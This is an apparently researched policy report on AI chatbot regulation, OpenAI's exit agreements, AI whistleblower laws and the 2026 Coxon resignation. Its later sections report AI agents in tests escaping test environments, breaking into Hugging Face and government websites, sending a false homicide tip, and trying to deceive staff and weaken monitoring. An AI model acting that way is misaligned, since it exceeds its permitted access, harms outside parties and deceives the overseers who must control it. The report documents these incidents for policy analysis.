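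The committee's long analysis lists deaths and violent attacks that people have linked to chatbots and does not mention the leaked rules. Legislators also named the law after Raine, whose parents supported it publicly. The deaths and the lawsuits over them therefore explain SB 1119 better than the leak does.

Opponents made practical and constitutional objections. TechNet, an industry group, thought time limits made little sense for a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. It also wrote that SB 243 had not been in force long enough for anyone to know whether it worked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had opposed SB 243 on First Amendment grounds, arguing that a required protocol on suicide regulates speech by its content. The committee's staff answered that text a machine generates by itself may not be anyone's protected expression. A federal judge had rejected Character.AI's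 free speech defence early in the Setzer case, but the parties settled, so no appeal court ruled on the question.

### Results by late 2026

As of early December 2026, the FTC is not known to have published any findings from its study. A penalty would require a separate investigation. In *FTC's Meador sees 'real harm' to kids from AI chatbots*, Meador told Miller and Kowarski (2025) that the potential harm to children was "particularly acute", but that the agency should not regulate a whole industry in advance. The subpoenas the FTC sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were part of a different inquiry.

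Attorneys general from 42 states and territories sent a second letter in December 2025 asking AI companies to adopt 16 safeguards. These included independent audits, safety tests before release, and channels and protections for employees who raise concerns. The letter was not binding. The states' $17 billion settlement with Meta in August 2026 came from their older investigation of Facebook and Instagram.

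In the meantime, Meta announced parental controls for its chatbots in October 2025, Character.AI banned users under 18, and OpenAI let parents link their accounts to their children's. The California committee attributed the changes at Character.AI and OpenAI to the lawsuits. New York's legislature passed a chatbot bill, and Virginia's sent two to a commission for study, according to JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

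No regulator is known to have penalised Meta for the rules themselves. The clearest direct results of the leak are Meta's deletion of passages from the rules, the retraining it announced two weeks later, Hawley's inquiry and the first letter from the attorneys general.

### Why officials reacted so quickly

Officials took 11 days to write to the industry and four weeks to send the FTC's orders, much faster than they have usually responded to warnings about advanced AI. A written policy made this easier because a company cannot blame a disturbing reply on its model's unpredictability when its own staff have approved that kind of reply. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, said that an algorithm that goes astray "can be fixed" but that Meta's guidelines "affirmatively authorize grooming".

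Earlier warnings on the same subject show how much the document mattered. Senator Ed Markey had urged Meta in 2023 not to offer chatbots to teenagers, but the company went ahead, according to his office's *Senator Markey Urges Meta to No Longer Allow Minors to Use AI* (2025). Horwitz's April 2025 article reported the chatbots' actual behavior but drew no comparable response from the states.

It was also easy to see who could be harmed. Parents could recognise the danger, and the Setzer and Raine families could testify about similar products, although the leaked rules did not name a child whom Meta's chatbots had harmed. Warnings about advanced AI often involve no identifiable victims.

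Finally, officials already had laws they could use, including the consumer protection and children's privacy laws under which the states were suing Meta. Meador wrote that chatbots are "products like any other" under consumer law. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that it was legally unsettled how to treat a company whose system produces troubling material itself instead of hosting a user's post. Officials could demand documents without resolving that question. By contrast, an employee who warns that a future model could escape human control may not be describing a breach of any existing law.

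The quickest responses were also the easiest, since letters and information orders need no new law. Meta could meet the most urgent demand by deleting a few passages and retraining its chatbots. A developer pressed to delay or abandon its most capable model would lose far more by agreeing.

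## OpenAI's exit agreements and the laws protecting AI employees

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week. In June, current and former employees argued publicly that whistleblower law could not help them, because it mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, and most of the dangers they feared did not involve breaking the law. In 2025, California passed a law to protect some AI employees, and senators have proposed a federal one.

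### The terms and their withdrawal

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit-sharing units, which they earned over several years (a process called vesting). They could sell the units only when the company arranged a sale. Departing staff received a letter telling them to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. The release contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, notes that this would have barred even criticism based only on publicly known facts. People who signed also could not mention that the agreement existed, which helps explain why outsiders learned of it so late.

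Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems became more powerful. He refused to sign its exit agreement, putting at risk equity units that Sayidali and colleagues value at nearly $2 million. Vox reported the agreement's terms on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause allowing it.

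On 22 May Vox published company documents that made it harder to believe Altman had not known about the clause. He had signed papers in April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel vested units or exclude former staff from sales, and two other senior executives had signed a letter stating the 60-day condition. Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but the documents did show that the threat was company policy and that Kokotajlo had not misunderstood his paperwork. The next day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

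Press coverage alone got OpenAI to drop the clause. OpenAI also had good reason to do so, since it needed to recruit researchers who could work elsewhere and it lost little by the change. But as LawAI points out, the law that had allowed the agreements stayed the same, and another company could still use similar ones.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

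The letter argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and dangers of their systems, have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and are required to tell governments very little. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, it said, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. The letter also called ordinary whistleblower protection inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

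They asked AI companies for four promises:

- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding vested pay.
- It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It will let current and former staff discuss risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

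OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. The letter did not describe a specific dangerous model, so it was weak evidence about how risky the companies' work was. Its legal argument was much stronger, because anyone could check it against the statutes, and private employees in most states lacked protection for warning about dangers that broke no law. The fourth promise was the most contentious because it would have let an employee decide when a company's secrets should become public.

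### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 it emerged that OpenAI whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to their letter, OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that OpenAI insisted its policy was never meant to bar disclosures to regulators.

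The SEC's ban on obstructing contact with the agency also applies to privately held companies such as OpenAI. The complaint therefore relied on an existing law, although the people who wrote it were mainly concerned about AI safety. Frances Haugen's lawyers had used securities law in a similar way. The SEC has not announced a case against OpenAI.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California was already considering protection for AI employees. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and included whistleblower clauses. The state Senate passed it on 21 May, only four days after the first Vox report, so the scandal probably did not prompt those clauses. Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI employee later supported the bill publicly, while OpenAI opposed it.

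Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He did not cite the whistleblower clauses as a reason. Transformer notes that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had criticised those clauses even in its letter supporting the bill.

Newsom then asked a group of academics to advise the state on advanced AI. Their report, published in draft in March 2025 and in final form that June, recommended more openness from developers. It also suggested that legislators consider protecting whistleblowers who report conduct that breaks no law, such as a company's failure to follow its own safety policy.

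Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that began mainly as a whistleblower measure. After the final report, he added requirements for companies to publish their safety plans. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Transformer reports that the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill, Anthropic supported it, and no individual AI company openly opposed it.

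The early draft of SB 53 that LawAI reviewed covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final law protects only employees with certain safety duties. The draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and legislators lowered the threshold to 50. LawAI also warned that the draft might not cover individual non-disclosure agreements, because it banned any "rule, regulation, or policy" that silenced whistleblowers but did not mention contracts. The final law bans such contracts too.

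This last change is the best evidence that the exit agreements influenced SB 53, because it deals with the method OpenAI had used. But it would have done little for Kokotajlo. Although the law stops a company from using a contract to block reports to officials or to certain people inside the company, an agreement never to criticise the company in public could still be lawful if it made an exception for those reports. SB 53 therefore addresses the practices described in the SEC complaint more than those Vox first exposed.

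### The federal bill and the defence amendment

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had criticised OpenAI's agreements in 2024, introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. The bill had five co-sponsors from both parties and went to the Senate committee on health, education and labour (U.S. Congress, 2025). MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would lead a matching bill in the House.

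The link to OpenAI's agreements is easier to see in the federal bill than in California's legislation. Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) justifies the bill by citing the "chilling effect" of AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements. The bill also bars employees from signing away their rights, so both its stated purpose and its wording correspond to what the disclosures revealed.

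In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the proposal had a better chance of reaching a vote. The senators submitted the amendment on 24 June, and it was "ordered to lie on the table", which means that the Senate received it but did not take it up at that point (Congressional Record, available on govinfo). The Senate Armed Services Committee had reported its version of the defence bill on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The committee's leaders released the negotiated text of the final bill on 8 December. At that point neither the amendment nor Grassley's original bill had become law.

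A broader proposal also includes whistleblower protections. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the 269-page draft in June 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The draft's contents list, in U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), puts these protections in the same part as transparency and independent verification for frontier AI developers.

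### How the laws compare

The European Union instead added AI to its existing whistleblower law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Article 87 extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the Vox report on OpenAI's agreements, so the report cannot have prompted this provision.

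*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees by the AI evaluation group METR, explains that protection under Article 87 starts in August 2026 and applies to people whose contracts are governed by EU law. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, nine months before that protection starts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, in which they promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. Meta declined to sign the code.

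New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 in many ways but does not create separate whistleblower protections. AI employees in New York must rely on section 740 of the state's labour law, which covers every industry.

| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | New York: section 740 | Federal: Grassley's bill (not yet law) |
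|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and contractors' workers | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| **What may be reported** | Substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and conduct that defeats its purpose | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
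| **To whom** | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues able to investigate | The company, national authorities or the AI Office; the public only under strict conditions | A supervisor or public body, usually after telling the employer | Congress, the US attorney general, regulators, police or managers |
| **Can a contract waive the right?** | No contract may block a protected report | No | Section 740 has no express ban | No, and employers cannot force claims into arbitration |
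| **Remedies** | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees, and damages under general state law | Compensation under national law; the employer must disprove retaliation | Job back, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages in serious cases | Job back, double lost pay with interest, and compensation |

California employees also have an older and broader law, section 1102.5 of the state's labour code. It protects employees in any job who report a suspected breach of any law to the government or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. SB 53 matters most for reports of dangers that break no law, which section 1102.5 does not cover.

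The American measures generally do not cover outside evaluators. Staff at an independent testing organisation may be the first to notice that a developer has concealed poor results, but they do not work for the developer. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that Grassley's bill would not protect these evaluators, and want it to cover anyone to whom a developer has given access to a private model under a written agreement. The EU directive is more likely to protect evaluators because it extends to people working for a company's contractors and suppliers.

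Another problem is pay in shares, which made OpenAI's threat so effective. Gitau and colleagues, who write for two organisations that campaign for stronger protections, cite self-reported figures showing that engineers at Anthropic typically earn about $557,000 a year, around half of it in equity. Grassley's bill would double the lost pay but does not mention equity. If a court counted only salary, doubling it would give such an engineer roughly one year's normal earnings for each year lost, with nothing extra for the retaliation. The bill would probably let employees recover shares that had vested, but courts have disagreed about unvested ones.

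Employees from abroad also risk losing their right to stay in the United States if they lose their jobs. Grassley's bill does not address this risk. Gitau and colleagues suggest giving these employees temporary permission to stay and work while a retaliation claim is pending.

### One concern under four laws

Suppose an employee thinks her company is testing a new model with too little monitoring. The model can run programs on the company's computers for hours, and hardly anyone checks what it has done. The company has not released the model, nobody has been hurt, and no law has been broken. She wants to tell a government official.

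Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026. It exploited a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

Under California's SB 53, whether an employee qualifies for whistleblower protection depends first on her job. An employee who assesses the risk of serious incidents qualifies, but an engineer on another team who happened to see the relevant logs does not, however good her evidence.

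She must then have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out an autonomous cyberattack or evading its developer's control.

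Poor monitoring could fit the last of these, but she would have to connect it to harm on that scale. If she feared that the model might escape and shut down hospital computers across a country, she would probably be protected. If she expected it to break into another company's systems and cause $200 million of damage, she would not be, even if this was far more likely. The threshold excludes many of the smaller failures that could warn of a larger one. She must also estimate the damage from something that has never happened, although she needs only reasonable grounds for her belief.

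Her position changes if the company has publicly promised to monitor its models during testing. Breaking that promise would violate SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. She could then report the breach without showing any risk of catastrophe, and so could the engineer on the other team, under section 1102.5. Employees therefore have more protection at a company with a detailed framework than at one that promised little, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

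**European Union.** Under the directive, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company was breaching the AI Act or defeating its purpose. The Act already requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so inadequate monitoring may count. She would still be protected if a regulator later found no breach, provided her belief was reasonable at the time.

Because the model is unreleased, the company could argue that its duties under the Act had not begun. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the company has signed the code of practice, the employee may be able to rely on that instead, because the company's promise under the code covers reports about systemic risks and does not depend on a breach. But a company's promise to regulators may be harder for an employee to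 enforce in court than a statutory right.

**New York.** She would need to reasonably believe that the testing posed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Because the law sets no minimum number of deaths and does not limit how the harm might occur, *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends its wording as a model for other states. The $200 million break-in might still fail the test if it threatened only property. She would also normally have to try to tell her employer before going to an official. A general complaint that monitoring was poor would probably not be specific enough, but evidence that the model had already tried to get around its restrictions might be.

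**Federal proposals.** Grassley's bill uses similar language but also covers dangers to national security, so it would be easier to apply to a model capable of cyberattacks. However, it protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger without defining an appropriate response. If she had complained to her manager, and the manager had arranged for someone to check a sample of the logs once a week, the company could argue that it had responded and that the law did not protect her. Gitau and colleagues say no other federal whistleblower law contains such a requirement and want Congress to delete it. Deleting it seems right, because she would otherwise have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate.

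If she told a journalist, none of the three American measures would protect her. The EU directive might, but only if she had already reported to an authority without result or met one of its other conditions for going public.

### Objections and replies

Companies worry most about trade secrets. LawAI accepts that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's methods by hiring one of the rival's employees, and that companies would then have less reason to invest in research. It proposes protecting only reports to a government office that can handle them securely. SB 53 largely does this, since it protects reports to officials and colleagues but not to competitors or the public.

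Since 2016, federal trade secret law has given immunity to people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. The employee in the example suspects no violation, so her company might still sue her over the secrets in her report, even where a whistleblower law protects her job. A court might treat such a lawsuit as illegal retaliation, but she could not be sure of this in advance.

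Security is a stronger reason to restrict public disclosures, because details of how a model helps with weapons or how it escaped its controls could help criminals or foreign governments. This concern is hard to reconcile with the fourth demand of the Right to Warn letter, and even campaigners have given conflicting advice. In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues proposed protecting people who go public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent, with an exception for classified information. That same month, Ganz and Koch, who both also worked on that proposal, advised against protecting public disclosure in American laws because it would be unprecedented there. The exception for classified information would not remove the security risk, because most of what AI companies know about dangerous capabilities is not classified.

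Critics can also object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for employers or employees to tell what it covers. Supporters reply that courts have interpreted the phrase for decades in cases brought by federal employees. Those cases are useful, but they mostly concerned more familiar hazards. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, told Transformer that it was less clear whether public health language would cover dangers such as AI systems that are unusually good at persuading people. SB 53 uses a numerical threshold, but this is little easier to apply, because nobody can measure the likely death toll of an untested system.

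The remaining objection is the burden on employers. Transformer reports that executives fear whistleblower protections would make their companies unmanageable and expose trade secrets. Differing state rules add to the burden. LawAI replies that these protections are a cheap way for governments to learn about risks and place few demands on companies compared with rules on how to build their models. This argument is persuasive for SB 53, which mainly requires companies to tell employees their rights, run an internal reporting channel and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. It is less persuasive for some of the additions that Gitau and colleagues want, which include prison sentences for managers and fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation.

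A legal right is also of little use to an employee who cannot prove why she lost her job. Grassley's bill would require her to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation when an employer acts against her within 90 days of a report, as California already does for reports of lawbreaking. OpenAI's dismissals of safety staff in 2026 have made the question of proof more pressing.

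### Company whistleblowing policies

In October 2024, three months after news of the SEC complaint, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer reviewed the policy and found it general, with few specific guarantees. Employees' reports went through the company's legal team, which would also defend the company if an employee later sued. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to become the second company to publish its policy, without a scandal or a regulator forcing it to. Alphabet and Meta did not answer questions about whether they would do the same.

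The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, has campaigned for companies to publish these policies, along with figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to them. OpenAI had not agreed to release such figures when Transformer reviewed its policy. Koch said one AI company, which he did not name, responded to the campaign with a letter from its lawyers demanding that the group stop.

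Since January 2026, SB 53 has required every frontier developer to tell covered employees about their rights. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Companies that have signed the European code promise to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and to make it easy to find, for example on a website.

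These rules partly meet the Right to Warn signatories' request for an anonymous process, but SB 53's internal channel leads to the company's own managers rather than an independent organisation. Outsiders will still have little means of judging whether the channels work. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of employees' reports to the state under SB 53, but companies do not have to publish figures on the complaints they handle themselves.

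## An Anthropic researcher's resignation and the government response in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that his employer and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". By mid-October the heads of both companies had called for slower AI development, six companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump, and the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress passed no law. Coxon released no internal documents. He resigned during a series of incidents in which AI systems being tested had entered other organisations' computers. The companies disclosed those incidents themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of the response was due to him.

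### The incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were working as agents, which carry out long computer tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by MPR News, notes that both developers paused some tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

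Anthropic reported its fourth incident the day after Coxon resigned. According to Lau and colleagues, it emerged later in September that OpenAI's agents had broken into or probed American and Australian government websites. In October, Anthropic said its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent a false tip about a homicide in Philadelphia. OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring.

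The incidents were strong evidence that developers did not fully control their own tests, because the companies had admitted them and the organisations affected could have contradicted a false account. They did not show that any existing model could threaten humanity, the danger Coxon warned about.

### What Coxon claimed

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In seven posts he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He predicted systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

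Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should make such a decision alone, and he said he was leaving the industry.

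The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as when Jan Leike, a head of safety research at OpenAI, resigned in 2024. Views include repeat visits, so fewer people probably saw the posts, but no earlier resignation from an AI company had drawn comparable attention.

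Without documents, readers had to rely on Coxon's position and judgment. Other employees could, however, confirm or dispute one of his claims by saying whether they shared the fear he described. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to produce one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo.

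This reaction was unusual, since Facebook and Twitter had attacked the accuracy or competence of their whistleblowers. It confirmed that senior people at Anthropic were worried, but not everything Coxon wrote. Hubinger believed the company was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with the accusation that it was acting irresponsibly, and his estimate covered the next ten years, a longer period than Coxon's. Agreement between colleagues also doesn't make a forecast reliable, because they work with the same systems and talk to the same people, and nobody has a tested method for estimating the probability of human extinction.

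### The sceptics' case

Some critics doubted Coxon's motives. Two days after the resignation, Bolt (2026) questioned it in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, an article on the conservative site Townhall that listed the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and "AI fearmongering" among its subjects. Political ties could help explain why someone spoke out two months before an election. They matter less here because the case did not depend on Coxon's word alone, as Hubinger endorsed the central claim while still working for Anthropic.

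Money is a less convincing motive. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon told Axios he had left two months before his stock options would have vested. If his account is accurate, he gave up money by leaving when he did.

Experts and former government evaluators made a more serious charge against the companies that agreed with him, Anthropic and OpenAI. They thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), another Associated Press report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training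 of its most advanced models.

AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September after industry leaders called for a slowdown. In October, Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is weak evidence of what its directors believe, since companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

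Anthropic's lobbying gives more support to the charge that companies wanted to shape the rules. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that the company circulated privately that month. Registered evaluators would assess the most advanced models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The government could ask a court to block a model only if a catastrophe on roughly the scale defined in California's SB 53 was foreseeable and imminent, and would result from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including SB 53. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under existing law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise the section on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.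 The draft does not prove that the warnings were insincere, because a company can sincerely fear its technology and still prefer mild regulation.

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a different objection. She told the Associated Press that talk of extinction was again drawing attention away from existing dangers, such as the military use of AI to kill people. This is a reasonable concern about public debate, but it applies less well to the official response, because federal investigators and agencies concentrated on the hacking incidents, which had already happened.

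### Promises to slow down

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. He also promised outside evaluators a place inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and said his company would match the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay without making similar promises.

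Four paying users of the companies' chatbots soon filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit shows a difficulty with relying on companies to solve the problem Coxon described. Each company fears falling behind if it slows down alone, but companies that agree to slow down together risk being sued. A government order for all of them to slow down would remove both risks.

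OpenAI went further on 25 September by pausing training of its most capable models. Three days later it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The pause began 17 days after Coxon resigned and on the day Politico reported the agents' access to US government websites, so the incidents are a likelier cause than the resignation. OpenAI was also about to face a *New York Times* report that its executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of tests. No regulator had ordered the pause, so the company could decide when to end it.

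### The White House accord

President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" designed to help China. On 14 September he said existing powers were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Five days later he announced that he would create an "AI Force" and appoint an official to oversee AI development. He also promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

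Yet on 29 September Trump signed an accord on the safety of advanced models with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to maintain internal controls and dedicated oversight teams, hire independent auditors, and let an independent committee review the auditors' findings.

These are substantial promises on paper. Auditors could discover problems that a company would rather not publish, and the commitments cover Meta and Google as well as the two companies Coxon had accused. But the accord is voluntary, so any company can abandon it. It also let the administration respond to public concern without asking Congress for a law that Trump had said he did not need.

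The "AI Force" became the Super Intelligence Force in October. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the end of January 2027.

### The Senate negotiations

Some reports credited Coxon with a breakthrough in Congress, although there was no agreed bill. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) stated on 12 September that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had become a co-sponsor of a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Two days later, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the three senators were still negotiating.

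A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Rozen that the senators were discussing a proposal to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable". If the government wanted to stop the release of a model it considered unsafe, the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. It therefore combined two of the issues that had held up the Kids Online Safety Act, a "duty of care" and limits on state law.

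On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bipartisan AI safety bill the following week. The next day, she described disputes over how far it should go in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut". At the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

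Other senators tried to fast-track two AI safety bills, but Republicans blocked the attempts in September. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, released her own principles for legislation, which included a federal role in testing, as reported in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Kingdon's idea of a policy window describes these weeks well. Senators recognised a problem and had several proposals, but an election was approaching, the president opposed new rules, and the negotiators could not agree on a text.

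### The New York City hearing

Coxon gave evidence on 5 October to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that this was the council's first hearing of all 51 members since 2022. Coxon testified voluntarily, but the council had subpoenaed two other former insiders: Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June.

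Coxon now said that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. These figures cannot be compared directly with Hubinger's because losing control, a takeover and extinction are different outcomes. All of the estimates are personal judgments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was.

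The witnesses' first-hand observations were more useful to legislators than their forecasts. Coxon said AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore". An auditor with access to a company's records could test that claim. Kokotajlo said the agents that broke into Hugging Face had earlier scored reasonably well on alignment tests, and that OpenAI took days to discover what they had done. If so, the tests might have missed the problem even if a law had required developers to run them before release.

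Turner described trying to change Google's policy from within. He objected to a contract with the Pentagon that, he said, placed no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He sent Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, but according to Turner, Google signed the contract before the executives had finished evaluating them. His account was evidence of how one company treated an internal report, and it had little to do with the incidents or the danger of losing control.

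### The FTC's subpoenas

The FTC was already investigating whether AI companies had broken consumer protection law. In mid-October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about the recent security incidents and the companies' safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

The demand for marketing materials suggests that the agency was considering a deception case like the one it brought against Facebook over Cambridge Analytica. Such a case would not require proof that AI endangers humanity. Coxon's posts would be of limited use in it, though he could testify about what managers knew.

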